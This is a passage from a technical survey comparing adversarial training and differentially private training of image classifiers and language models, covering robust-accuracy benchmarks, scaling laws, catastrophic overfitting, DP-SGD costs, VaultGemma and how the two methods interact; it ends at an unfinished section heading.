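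Measured robust accuracy can depend heavily on the attack used. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that one CIFAR-10 network at r = 16/255 had a robust accuracy of 36% against 10-step PGD, 26% against 20-step PGD, 23% against 50-step PGD and 16% against AutoAttack. The difference is often smaller at the more common r = 8/255. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) puts the usual gap between 40-step PGD and AutoAttack at about one percentage point.

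RobustBench is a public leaderboard that ranks networks using AutoAttack. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes AutoAttack as the leaderboard's current standard tool. New defences could adapt to AutoAttack without becoming more robust, so *RobustBench*, the paper behind the leaderboard, invites outsiders to contribute adaptive attacks. The leaderboard has separate columns for the AutoAttack score and the lowest robust accuracy from any known attack.

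The two columns differ for MeanSparse, a step that other researchers added to an already trained network to smooth out small variations in its internal features. According to RobustBench, MeanSparse raised the AutoAttack score of the leading CIFAR-10 network from 73.71% to 75.28%. An adaptive attack that replaced the added step with a smooth approximation when computing gradients then cut the score to 73.10%, slightly below the original network's. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, the same attack cut the score from 44.78% to 42.25%, also below the original network's 42.66%.

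A leaderboard score measures resistance to the attacks tried so far, within one perturbation budget. A network with a backdoor triggered by a bright patch could therefore score as well as one without a backdoor. Small differences between scores may also be due to chance. The ImageNet test in *EasyRobust* (2025) uses 5,000 sampled images, so a score near 60% has a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points.

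### Clean and robust accuracy

On CIFAR-10 the usual budget is r = 8/255, or eight of the 255 steps between the darkest and brightest value of each colour. Mądry and colleagues reached a robust accuracy of 45.8% with this budget in 2017, and Bartoldson and colleagues reached 73.71% in 2024. Wu, Song and colleagues reported the highest figure since then in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (2025). They replaced the usual wide convolutional network with a vision transformer, which splits an image into patches and learns how they relate. Their result was not on the leaderboard in April 2026, so outsiders may have tested it less thoroughly than the others.

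| CIFAR-10 network, r = 8/255 | Parameters | Generated training images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues, wide residual network | about 46 million | none | 87.3% | 45.8% (20-step PGD) |
| Bartoldson and colleagues, WideResNet-82-8 | 79 million | 300 million | 93.11% | 71.59% (AutoAttack) |
| Bartoldson and colleagues, WideResNet-94-16 | about 365 million | 300 million | 93.68% | 73.71% (AutoAttack) |
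| Wu and colleagues, ViT-L/2 | about 300 million | 50 million | 95.76% | 74.97% (AutoAttack) |

On ImageNet the usual budget is half as large, r = 4/255. *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers* (2022) claimed the record with 74.36% clean and 38.61% robust accuracy, using Swin-B, a transformer with about 88 million parameters. *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022) reported 47.60% robust accuracy for XCiT-L12, which has about 104 million parameters.

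*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) analysed 186 networks from RobustBench, the newest from 2024. The top ImageNet entry, a Swin-L transformer with about 197 million parameters and MeanSparse added, had 78.80% clean and 62.12% robust accuracy. Its AutoAttack score needs the same caution as the corrected scores on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. By Bunzel's count, 29 of the 30 ImageNet networks used no additional training data, but such data can help. One giant vision transformer trained on web-scale data beat the ImageNet record of its time by 11.4 points.

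Measuring how much clean accuracy a network loses when it is made robust requires knowing the same network's accuracy after ordinary training. Bunzel looked up that figure for almost every entry. On average, the robust networks were less accurate on clean images by 7.59 points on CIFAR-10, 8.52 points on ImageNet and 17.47 points on CIFAR-100.

These averages are approximate because about half of the comparisons use a related architecture, as nobody had published a figure for the exact one. With exact matches only, the gap is 7.92 points on CIFAR-10 and 13.96 on CIFAR-100. The averages may also understate the loss of accuracy, because some of the robust networks were trained on extra images that were not used for the ordinary networks. *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* offers a more direct comparison, because the same group trained its three transformers both ways. Ordinary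 training gave 80% to 83% clean accuracy on ImageNet, and adversarial training lowered this by about 10 points.

The loss of clean accuracy has shrunk over time. Bunzel finds that robust ImageNet networks published in 2019 had an average clean accuracy of 62.56%, compared with 77.35% for those published in 2024. This is compatible with Yang and colleagues' view that training methods cause much of the loss, although the networks and their architectures also changed.

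### Robust overfitting and generated images

In robust overfitting, a network loses robustness on test images late in training while still becoming more robust on its training images. One remedy is to stop early. Wang and colleagues, who held the CIFAR-10 record in 2023, set aside 1,024 training images, attacked them with 40-step PGD after every epoch (one pass through the training set) and kept the version of the network that did best on them.

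Another remedy is to train on more data. Suitable photographs are scarce, so trainers use a diffusion model, an image generator that starts from random noise and removes it step by step. The generator is trained on CIFAR-10, but it can produce millions of images that differ from the originals.

Wu and colleagues measured the effect by training a smaller vision transformer, ViT-B/2, for 1,000 epochs on different mixtures of original and generated images. They had 50 million generated images and tested robustness with 40-step PGD.

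| Share of generated images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 77.16% | 56.85% |
| 50% | 93.28% | 71.29% |
| 90% | 94.40% | 73.77% |
| 100% | 94.41% | 73.56% |

The generated images raised robust accuracy by almost 17 points and clean accuracy by slightly more. This is consistent with a theorem by Schmidt and colleagues that learning a robust classifier can take far more examples than learning an accurate one. Wu and colleagues used the network from the end of training for their main results, without early stopping.

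Image quality matters as well as quantity. Bartoldson and colleagues measured the quality of images from several generators by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which is 0 when the statistics of generated and real images match. With the same amount of computation, better images gave a lower loss. A network they trained only on generated images reached a robust accuracy of 71.7%, higher than any earlier network whose training data included real images.

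### How far scaling can go

To predict what more computation would buy, Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million generated images. They then fitted a formula for the loss L on attacked test images. For N parameters and D training images of perfect quality, it is

$$L=\frac{6.69}{N^{0.24}}+\frac{9.89}{D^{0.23}}+0.48$$

A larger network shrinks the first term and more data shrinks the second, but the constant 0.48 remains. They convert the loss L into robust accuracy with the linear function 1.2575 − 0.7496L. At L = 0.48 this gives 90%, the highest robust accuracy the formula allows. With images from one of their best generators, the constant is 0.56 and the limit drops to 84%.

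Progress towards the limit is slow because the exponents are small. Halving the first term takes 18 times as many parameters, and halving the second takes 20 times as many images. Computation grows with the number of parameters times the number of images, so halving both terms takes about 370 times as much. Bartoldson and colleagues' record network took just over 10²¹ arithmetic operations, and they estimate that reaching human performance would require about 10³⁰, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of 2024.

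To find out why the limit is below 100%, three members of the research team and GPT-4 classified the 2,629 attacked images that the record network got wrong. An image counted as valid if at least two of the four labelled it correctly, or if one person did so with high confidence. The 727 images that met neither condition were considered invalid, meaning that the attack had removed the original object or made it look like another one. Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy was 79.49%.

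The three people would have averaged 90.46% on the whole test set, assuming they would correctly classify every attacked image the network got right. This is close to the limit from the formula, though the sample is small and the testers belonged to the team that proposed the formula. The attack also targeted the network, not the people. Still, the invalid images show that r = 8/255 is sometimes enough to change what a small picture depicts, so a network should not be expected to recover the original label in those cases.

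Wu and colleagues have since beaten the record by 1.26 points. If an epoch means the usual 50,000 images, their 10,000 epochs amount to 500 million training images, the same number Bartoldson and colleagues used for their best network. The gain probably came from the transformer and its training settings rather than a longer run. Bartoldson and colleagues had fitted their formula only to wide convolutional networks, and they expected further progress to require better architectures and training algorithms. The new record is still too far below the predicted limit to test it.

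### The computation behind each update

Each step of a PGD attack takes one forward pass through the network to compute the loss and one backward pass to compute the gradient. The weight update that follows the attack takes one more pair of passes. Training with a 10-step attack therefore takes 11 pairs of passes per weight update, compared with one in ordinary training.

The number of arithmetic operations rises somewhat less. In ordinary training, a backward pass costs about as much as two forward passes, because it computes gradients for both the weights and the activations. An attack step needs no gradients for the weights, so its backward pass costs only about one forward pass. Measured in forward passes, ordinary training costs 3 per update and adversarial training costs 2K + 3, which gives the ratio

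$$\frac{2K+3}{3}$$

With K = 10 attack steps, an adversarial training update takes about 7.7 times as much computation as an ordinary update. With the 40 steps that Mądry and colleagues used on MNIST, it takes about 28 times as much. TRADES, which compares the outputs on the clean and attacked images, takes 9 times as much, also with 10 steps, based on Bartoldson and colleagues' count of 27 forward passes.

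Attempts to set records also need far more updates than ordinary training. Wu and colleagues report 3.18 updates per second for ViT-L/2, with batches of 1,024 images, on a TPU v4-256, a large group of Google's machine-learning chips. At that speed, processing 500 million images takes about 43 hours. After training, the network classifies an image with a single forward pass, whereas randomized smoothing needs many.

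### Single-step training and catastrophic overfitting

Taking fewer attack steps reduces computation. FGSM-RS takes a single FGSM step from a random point within the budget, so K = 1 and the ratio above is only 1.7. Other variants choose the starting point differently. For example, FGSM-MEP uses perturbations from earlier epochs.

Single-step training can fail suddenly. When Zhao and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a common small network, on CIFAR-10 with FGSM-RS at r = 16/255, its robustness collapsed in the 13th epoch.

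| Test | Best version during training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 54.69% | 80.80% |
| FGSM | 34.31% | 76.62% |
| 10-step PGD | 26.01% | 0% |
| AutoAttack | 12.63% | 0% |

This is catastrophic overfitting. Someone who tested the network only on clean images and FGSM attacks would think it had improved greatly. The risk increases with the perturbation budget. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) compares a single-step method, N-FGSM, with 10-step PGD training on CIFAR-100 at four budgets. At the three smaller budgets, N-FGSM's accuracy against AutoAttack was at most 1.1 points lower than that of PGD training. At the largest, N-FGSM fell to 0.00%, while PGD training had 4.13% and N-AAER, a modified single-step method from the same work, had 3.46%.

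Zhao and colleagues explain the collapse as something like a backdoor that the network acquires without an attacker. FGSM uses the correct label to compute its perturbation, so the perturbation can carry a faint pattern that depends on the class. The network learns to recognise this pattern like a trigger, so it classifies FGSM images correctly without becoming robust. It fails against other attacks because they do not produce the pattern.

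To test this, researchers kept a running average of the FGSM perturbations for each class and penalized new perturbations for being close to it. The penalty was meant to make the network forget any pattern shared by the images of a class. The collapse did not occur, and the final network scored 14.76% against AutoAttack. Methods for removing backdoors also helped. After a collapse, fine-tuning all the weights on clean images for one epoch restored robustness, although the collapse tended to return as single-step training continued.

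Collapsed networks also had a few weights far from their layer's average. Zhao and colleagues added a penalty that is negligible for most weights but grows exponentially once a weight differs from the layer's average size by more than about ten times that average. With this penalty, FGSM-RS stayed stable in all three runs and reached 74.84% accuracy on clean data and 15.70% against AutoAttack. With FGSM-MEP, the figures were 65.33% and 22.21%.

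One measurement by Zhao and colleagues fits the explanation less well. FGSM perturbations within a class resembled one another less than PGD perturbations did, but they should have resembled one another more if they shared a strong pattern. They reply that the network's predictions on FGSM images of the same class were more uniform. The penalty experiment is better evidence because it intervenes on the proposed cause, though penalizing perturbations could also stabilize training for other reasons.

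The pattern also differs clearly from a planted backdoor because it comes from the trainer's own attack and leads to the correct label, so it does not give an outsider control over the output. Zhao and colleagues see a closer match in "unlearnable" data, where every training image carries an added perturbation so that networks learn the perturbation instead of the objects. With one perturbation per class on CIFAR-10, ordinary training gave a clean accuracy of 10.05%, no better than guessing, while adversarial training gave 86.89%. The weight penalty did about as well with much less computation when the perturbations were small, but it was less effective when they were as large as 8/255.

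### Attacks of another kind

Robustness to one threat model does not imply robustness to another. On CIFAR-10, an attacker with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 can change a single colour value by 0.5, about 16 times what the ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 allows. Training only against ℓ∞ attacks does not expose the network to such changes.

In practice, some robustness carries over to attacks not used in training, and the network's design affects how much. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, Singh, Croce and Hein (2023) trained vision transformers and modern convolutional networks against ℓ∞ attacks. Both kinds of network usually begin by cutting the image into separate patches. When they replaced this first stage with a few convolutional layers and adjusted the training, the networks became more robust to ℓ∞ attacks, and robustness to other kinds of attack improved even more.

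The loss of clean accuracy also depends on the threat model. Bunzel finds that CIFAR-10 networks trained against ℓ2 changes of up to 0.5 lose an average of 3.50 points of clean accuracy, less than half the loss for ℓ∞ changes of 8/255. The ViT-L/2 that Wu and colleagues trained against ℓ2 changes of the same size had 97.00% clean and 86.06% robust accuracy.

### Attacks made on another network

An attacker who cannot see a network's weights can make adversarial examples on a substitute and hope that they transfer. Awad and colleagues tested whether adversarially training the substitute affects this transfer. They assembled 36 architectures, each in an ordinary and an adversarially trained version. To reduce the computation needed for adversarial training, they used each backward pass to update both the weights and the perturbation. For the transfer test, they chose four small architectures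 as substitutes and eight larger ones as targets. They made adversarial versions of 2,000 ImageNet images on each substitute, with r = 16/255, and measured the targets' accuracy on them.

| Substitute | Adversarially trained targets | Ordinary targets |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained | 13.16% | 26.58% |
| Ordinary | 48.09% | 32.88% |

Lower figures mean the attack transferred better. Switching to an adversarially trained substitute lowered accuracy by about 6 points on ordinary targets and about 35 on adversarially trained targets. The pattern held both within and between convolutional networks and transformers. Awad and colleagues suggest that adversarial training leads different networks to rely on similar features, so an attack on one also works on the others. The invalid images found by Bartoldson and colleagues are consistent with this explanation, since an attack strong enough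 to fool a robust network sometimes changed what people saw in the image too.

This experiment used a perturbation budget four times the usual one for ImageNet, and the figures might differ at r = 4/255. Even so, robust targets' 48% score against ordinary substitutes would be a poor guide to their security, because an attacker can train or download a robust substitute. Awad and colleagues recommend that researchers also test how well attacks made on a robust network transfer to others.

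## Measured costs of differentially private training

Private training from scratch usually reduces accuracy more than adversarial training does. In *Unlocking High-Accuracy Differentially Private Image Classification through Scale*, De, Berrada and colleagues (2022) trained a 40-layer network on CIFAR-10 with DP-SGD. It scored 81.4% at ε = 8 and 56.4% at ε = 1, compared with over 95% after ordinary training. Networks pretrained on public images lose far less accuracy, although they do less well on medical images.

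### Where the accuracy goes

Clipping can change the direction of the average gradient. For example, if a model has a single weight and three images give gradients of 1, 1 and −5, the average is −1. Clipping with a norm of C = 1 changes the gradients to 1, 1 and −1, which average about 0.33, so the training program moves the weight the wrong way. A larger C would reduce this bias, but the noise grows in proportion to C. De and colleagues note that a wide range of clipping norms works about equally well, as long as C is small enough and the trainer adjusts the step size. This suggests that the noise does more harm than the bias.

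For a batch of B examples, the noise on each weight of the averaged gradient has standard deviation σC/B. Over p weights, the whole noise vector has a length of about

$$\frac{\sigma C\sqrt{p}}{B}$$

The averaged gradient can't be longer than C, and it reaches that length only if all the examples' gradients point in the same direction. Take C = 1, σ = 0.614 and a billion weights. With a batch of 1,024, the noise on each weight is about 0.0006 and the noise vector has a length of 19, at least 19 times that of the averaged gradient. With a batch of 517,989, the noise on each weight is about 0.0000012 and the noise vector has a length of 0.04. The trainer could lower σ somewhat with the smaller batch, because each step would use less of the privacy budget, but matching the larger batch's noise level would require a σ of 0.0012, which is far too little noise to hide an example.

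De and colleagues found that a 40-layer network beat a 16-layer one by 1.9 points at ε = 8 and by 1.0 at ε = 2, but was 0.4 points behind at ε = 1, the strictest setting. Except at that setting, their results contradict several researchers' conclusion that large networks were unsuitable for private training because the noise vector grows with the square root of the number of weights.

The privacy budget also limits the number of training steps, and DP-SGD rules out batch normalization, a standard component of image networks. Batch normalization rescales each image's activations using the other images in the batch, so one image can affect the gradients of all the others. De and colleagues replaced it, then added other changes one at a time. They kept ε at 8 throughout and measured accuracy on CIFAR-10 images held back from training.

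| Change, added in turn | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No batch normalization, batch of 256 | 50.8% |
| Group normalization, which uses one image at a time | 66.3% |
| Batch of 4,096 | 70.0% |
| Weight standardization, which rescales the convolution weights | 71.2% |
| 16 randomly cropped or flipped copies of each image | 78.4% |
| Averaging the weights over training steps | 79.7% |

The extra copies cost no privacy because the program averages their gradients before clipping, so each image still contributes a single clipped gradient.

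### Accuracy at a stated ε

Abadi and colleagues introduced DP-SGD in 2016 and used pre-training to improve its results on CIFAR-10. Before De and colleagues' work, the best private network trained without extra data reached 71.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 7.5, and an earlier attempt on ImageNet reached only 6.9% at ε = 13.2. De and colleagues improved on both results, and pre-training made a much larger difference. JFT-4B in the table is an internal Google collection of four billion labelled images.

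| Private dataset | Pre-training data | ε = 1 | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | none | 56.8% | 65.9% | 73.5% | 81.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | 94.7% | 95.4% | 96.1% | 96.7% |
| ImageNet | none | not reported | not reported | not reported | 32.4% |
| ImageNet | JFT-4B | 84.4% | 85.6% | 86.0% | 86.7% |

Fine-tuning the same JFT-4B network on ImageNet without privacy gave 88.5% accuracy, so private training at ε = 8 lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points. These values of ε cover only the final training runs. De and colleagues tuned their settings on the same data and did not count the privacy loss from tuning.

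Progress in training from scratch has been slow since then. *DP-MicroAdam* (Hudişteanu, Kalinin and Cyffers, 2025) changed the optimizer so that each step uses only the largest 1% or so of the noisy gradient's entries and saves the rest for later. At ε = 8, a network trained this way reached 38.1% accuracy on ImageNet, slightly below the 39.2% that the paper cites as the best result, from 2023. Privately fine-tuning a public transformer gave 97.1% on CIFAR-10, compared with 98.5% without privacy, and 83.6% on CIFAR-100, compared with 90.5%. The drop in accuracy was about five times as large on CIFAR-100, the harder task.

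*Private Training & Data Generation by Clustering Embeddings* (2025) claims a new best result for private training on CIFAR-10, using a small network trained on synthetic embeddings (lists of numbers that represent images). In *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning (Extended Version)*, Bao and Bindschaedler (2025) find no consensus on which techniques work best and note that differences in code, data and network design make results hard to compare directly.

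### Public pre-training and its critics

Private fine-tuning protects only the data used for fine-tuning. Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini, in *Position* (2022), question whether a model pre-trained on web data should be called private, since that data can include personal information published without the consent of the people it describes. They warn that the label could cause harm and reduce public trust in differential privacy. They also note that pre-training has helped the largest models most, and users can't run these on their own devices, so they would have to send their private data to an outside company.

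According to *Advancing Differential Privacy* (2023), the public data used for pre-training may be unlabelled or come from a different domain, and several groups have privately fine-tuned large language models with only modest losses. The privacy guarantee for the fine-tuning data holds whatever the pre-training data contained, as long as the two do not overlap. A hospital that privately fine-tunes a public network on its patients' scans therefore gives those patients the stated protection, but not the people whose data went into the public network. Protecting them as well requires pre-training on data free of personal information, or pre-training privately.

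Tramèr and colleagues also doubt that the usual benchmarks show how well pre-training works on sensitive data. CIFAR-10 and ImageNet both consist mostly of everyday objects, so pre-training on one prepares a model unusually well for the other. Two of these critics later helped test models on medical images in *Rethinking Benchmarks for Differentially Private Image Classification* (Mokhtari, Kodeiri and colleagues, 2026). The study used CheXpert, a set of chest X-rays, and EyePACS, a set of retinal photographs for diagnosing diabetic eye disease. It scored models by AUC, for which guessing gives 50% and a perfect ranking of cases gives 100%.

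On EyePACS, a network trained privately from scratch reached an AUC of 57.7% at ε = 8. Pre-training the same type of network on ImageNet's everyday photographs raised this to 80.8%. Without privacy, the pre-trained network reached 83.6%, while the best published model has reached 95.1%. Most of the remaining gap to the best model at ε = 8 therefore comes from the choice of network and training method. At ε = 1, the pre-trained network reached only 69.3%, and privacy accounts for more than half of the gap.

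On CheXpert at ε = 1, a network pre-trained on ImageNet had an AUC of about 78.5%, only slightly higher than the 78.2% of a network with fixed, hand-designed filters and no public data. *The pretraining domain outweighs the training objective in setting the privacy-utility trade-off* (2026) reports a much larger benefit from pre-training on the same dataset, from 52.9% to 67.2% at ε ≤ 1, but its comparison network started from random weights, a much weaker baseline than hand-designed filters. Even at ε ≤ 9, its network with ImageNet pre-training scored 69.3%, compared with 81.8% without privacy.

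Techniques that work on CIFAR-10 don't always work on other datasets. Mokhtari and colleagues found that training on several altered copies of each image generally helped performance on CheXpert but tended to hurt it on EyePACS.

### The computation behind each update

Ordinary training doesn't need the gradient of a single example, because the program can compute the sum for the whole batch directly. DP-SGD must compute the length of each example's gradient before adding the gradients up. Storing them all becomes impossible as models and batches grow. For a model with a billion weights, one gradient takes 4 gigabytes at 4 bytes per weight, so a batch of 517,989 examples would take about 2 petabytes.

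One way around this is to process a few examples at a time and keep only the running sum of their clipped gradients. Another is ghost clipping, which computes the length of a gradient without building it. In a fully connected layer, let a be the input for one example and g the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output. The gradient for the layer's weights is the matrix $g a^{\top}$, and its length is

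$$\|g a^{\top}\| = \|g\|\cdot\|a\|$$

For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, ghost clipping needs to store 2,000 numbers per example instead of a million. It combines each example's gradient lengths from all layers into one length, multiplies the example's loss by min(1, C/length), and runs a second backward pass over the whole batch, which produces the sum of the clipped gradients. An update takes about as much computation as 5 forward passes, instead of 3.

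It does not reduce the batch size, which often accounts for most of the computation. De and colleagues got their best CIFAR-10 result without extra data using batches of 16,384 images, with 32 altered copies of each. Every update therefore processed 524,288 images, more than ten times the size of the training set. Hudişteanu and colleagues list De and colleagues' ImageNet training run at 4 days on 32 H100 chips. Their own run took 8.5 days on 8 chips, about half as much chip time, and produced a model that was nearly 6 percentage points more accurate.

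### Scaling laws for private language models

Scaling laws predict a model's loss from its size, its data and the computation spent on training. McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, worked them out for private training. They trained models with 4.5 million to 778 million parameters to fill in missing words, both without noise and at 18 values of the noise-batch ratio, which is the noise on each weight of the averaged gradient (σ/B when C = 1).

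All the experiments used batches of 1,024. McKenna and colleagues assumed that a larger batch helps mainly by lowering the noise-batch ratio. They could compute this ratio for any ε, dataset size, batch size and number of steps, then use their measurements to find the expected loss. This let them compare many possible training runs without carrying them out. If larger batches also help in other ways, the method underestimates their benefit.

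The best private models were much smaller than ordinary ones. With a budget of 10²² arithmetic operations, the best size was about 10⁸ parameters, compared with about 10¹⁰ without privacy. The usual recommendation for ordinary language models is 20 training tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter. For private training with ε between 1 and 10, a good ratio was typically between 1,000 and 100,000 tokens per parameter.

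More computation also stops helping at some point. With data from 10⁸ people and ε = 1, the loss hardly fell beyond about 10²⁰ operations, where the best model had 114 million parameters. Once the batch is large enough, enlarging it further reduces the noise-batch ratio only if the trainer also has more data or accepts a larger ε. McKenna and colleagues estimate that optimally training a billion-parameter model could take data from a billion people, an ε of about 10 and 10²³ operations. For comparison, non-private scaling laws suggest a model of about 20 billion parameters with about 2 billion examples.

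### VaultGemma

*VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) describes a model of about a billion parameters that Google planned using these laws, with some refinements. Its pre-training was differentially private from the start, with ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, and the unit of privacy is a sequence of 1,024 tokens. Training took 100,000 steps with an average batch of 517,989 sequences, on 2,048 of Google's TPU chips. Each chip processed four sequences in parallel, 64 times per update.

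The model processed about 53 trillion tokens in total, or 53,000 per parameter, which is within the range McKenna and colleagues found. By their formula, this took about 3 × 10²³ operations. The refined scaling law predicted the final loss to within 1%.

| Test | VaultGemma, 1 billion parameters | Gemma 3, 1 billion | GPT-2, 1.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-E, school science questions | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
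| HellaSwag, choosing a sensible continuation | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| SIQA, social situations | 46.2 | 49.3 | not reported |
| TriviaQA, general knowledge | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Gemma 3 and GPT-2 were trained without differential privacy. Sinha and colleagues conclude that private training now produces models about as useful as non-private ones from about five years earlier. However, they detected no memorized text when they prompted the privately trained VaultGemma with the first 50 tokens of about a million training samples, while all the non-private Gemma models they tested had memorized some.

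Sinha and colleagues presented VaultGemma as the largest openly released language model with fully private training. *Protecting Private Code in IDE Autocomplete using Differential Privacy* (2026) describes it as the first such model with a billion parameters. Researchers were still using it as their example of private pre-training in September 2026.

### Rare facts and small groups

Private training reduces accuracy unevenly, because it mostly removes patterns that only a few examples support. VaultGemma's 13 trillion training tokens make up about 13 billion sequences, so each sequence entered about 4 batches during the whole run. With C = 1, a sequence could shift the weights in any one direction by at most 4 units in total. The noise in that direction, added up over 100,000 steps, had a standard deviation of about 194. About 48 sequences would therefore each have to shift the weights by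 the full 4 units in the same direction to match the typical noise. This rough estimate treats every step as equally large.

Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, tested how differentially private training affects a model's ability to learn facts. They trained GPT-2, a small language model, for 15 epochs on invented facts, such as the capital of a fictional country. Without noise, the pre-trained version learned facts that appeared once per epoch. At ε = 30 it needed 60 appearances per epoch, and at ε = 13 or less it learned none of the facts, even those that appeared 60 times per epoch.

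They also had several models write Wikipedia articles and measured the share of claims that the real articles supported. On science topics, VaultGemma scored 39.5%, while the non-private Gemma 2, which had the same mix of training data but twice as many parameters, scored 50.3%. VaultGemma did about the same as GPT-2 XL, which scored 39.1%, even though VaultGemma's training data probably included the articles and GPT-2 XL's predate them. The scores come from an automatic checker that often disagreed with human judges, though human ratings in a separate fine-tuning test also favoured the non-private model.

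The same reasoning applies to groups of people. If a medical dataset contains few patients from some group, the training signal for features specific to that group is weak relative to the noise. Clipping may add to the problem, because a network that does badly on a group tends to have large gradients for its members, and clipping shrinks large gradients the most. Bagdasaryan, Poursaeed and Shmatikov made the general claim in the title of a 2019 paper, *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*. Average accuracy can hide a drop for one group, so a trainer needs to measure accuracy for each group separately. Experiments by Ramesh and colleagues support the mechanism, but they concern rare facts and do not show how much accuracy any group of people loses.

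### What one unit of ε protects

A stated ε applies to one training example, and the trainer decides what counts as an example. For VaultGemma, it is a sequence of 1,024 tokens. A document of 10,000 tokens fills about ten sequences, so group privacy gives it an ε of 20 instead of 2. At that ε, including the document could multiply the probability of a given training outcome by up to about 500 million. The training data may also contain up to seven copies of a document, and each copy counts as a separate unit under the guarantee. McKenna and colleagues warn that private training on user data may need a guarantee for each user.

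The choice of privacy unit also affects how much training the privacy budget allows. VaultGemma could have a billion parameters and still be trained at ε = 2 partly because its data contained about 13 billion units, more than any dataset with one unit per person could contain.

A per-image privacy guarantee is also weaker for patients with several medical images. CheXpert has 224,316 images from 64,540 patients, or about 3.5 per patient. If the guarantee is ε = 1 per image, it weakens to ε = 4 for a patient with four images.

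A guarantee can also cover just part of an example. *End-to-End Differential Privacy in Training Deep Neural Network Classifiers* (2026) reports 82.96% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 1, compared with 56.4% for DP-SGD. But its method protects only the images, while DP-SGD also protects the labels, so the higher accuracy comes with a weaker guarantee at the same ε. A guarantee for the images alone also does not limit the effect of the label changes in a dirty-label backdoor attack.

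## How each method affects the other's goal

Private training can make a model much easier to fool with adversarial examples, though this depends more on the training settings than on ε. Adversarial training often makes it easier for an attacker to find out which examples the trainer used. Models trained with both methods at once are less robust than those from adversarial training alone, and usually less accurate.

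### Private models under attack

*Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (Tursynbek, Petiushko and Oseledets, 2020) trained a small convolutional network on MNIST twice, once with ordinary SGD and once with DP-SGD at an ε below 5, then attacked both with 40-step PGD.

| Test images | Ordinary network | Private network |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 99.1% | 96.5% |
| PGD, r = 0.1 | 80.4% | 60.9% |
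| PGD, r = 0.2 | 10.2% | 4.4% |
| PGD, r = 0.3 | 1.0% | 0.2% |

The private network started 2.6 points behind and was almost 20 points behind at r = 0.1. The gap closed at larger budgets only because neither network got much right. The private network also did worse on images with blur, fog and other defects not caused by an attacker. Its average accuracy over 31 such defects was 74.7%, compared with 90.7% for the ordinary network. With fog, it was 27.0%, compared with 91.6%.

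On CIFAR-10, the private network was 11 percentage points less accurate than the non-private one on clean images, so Tursynbek and colleagues thought comparing their accuracy under attack would be uninformative. Instead, they estimated each image's distance from the nearest decision boundary by dividing the correct class's lead in score by the fastest rate at which changing the pixels could shrink it. The average distance was about 11% shorter for the private network.

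Boenisch, Sperl and Böttinger (2021), in *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy*, used only MNIST but tested two networks, many DP-SGD settings and different kinds of attack. One of these, the boundary attack, needs no gradients. It starts from an image that the network already misclassifies and moves it step by step towards the original, checking after each step that the network still misclassifies it. The table gives the share of images for which this attack succeeded with a change of ℓ2 norm 1.

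| Training | LeNet | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SGD | 27.5% | 19.1% |
| DP-SGD, σ = 1.3, C = 1 | 38.5% | 21.6% |
| DP-SGD, σ = 1.3, C = 10 | 57.2% | 86.9% |
| DP-SGD, σ = 2, C = 10 | 65.2% | 98.3% |
| DP-SGD, σ = 3, C = 10 | 91.5% | 93.6% |

Boenisch and colleagues conclude that DP-SGD reduces robustness, but it did not do so in every test. With σ = 1.3 and C = 1, the private versions of both networks resisted changes of length 2 slightly better than the ordinary versions. Raising C from 1 to 10 with the same σ left ε unchanged, since ε does not depend on C, but it quadrupled the attack's success on the second network.

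### Gradient masking

Some private networks in these experiments looked robust to PGD. When the second network was trained with C = 10 and σ = 2 or 3, the attack stopped making progress after about ten steps and never fooled the network on all the images, even at r = 0.3. Tursynbek and colleagues had seen a similar plateau with FGSM at large clipping norms and took it as a sign that a network can be both private and robust.

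Boenisch and colleagues attribute the plateau to gradient masking, in which a network still has adversarial examples but its gradients no longer help an attacker find them. PGD changes each pixel according to the sign of its gradient, so it leaves a pixel with a zero gradient unchanged. The private networks had more zero gradients than the ordinary ones, and their other gradients were often extremely large. The networks on which PGD plateaued were among the easiest for the boundary attack to fool, as the last two rows of the table show.

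They also chose DP-SGD settings to produce masking. For one such network, Carlini and Wagner's gradient-based attack needed changes of ℓ2 length 1.82 to succeed on all images, compared with 1.20 for the ordinary network. By that measure, the private network was about 50% more robust. But the boundary attack fooled it on 82.7% of images at length 1, compared with 19.1% for the ordinary network and 95.3% for another masked network. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) cites this rise from 19% to 95% as an increase in membership inference, which is a privacy attack, but the figures come from the boundary attack.

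A tester can check for masking by comparing attacks. An attack should succeed more often with more steps or a larger budget, and it should always succeed when the size of the change is unlimited. A gradient-based attack should do better than one that uses only the network's outputs, and better than adversarial examples copied from a similar network.

### The effect of the training settings

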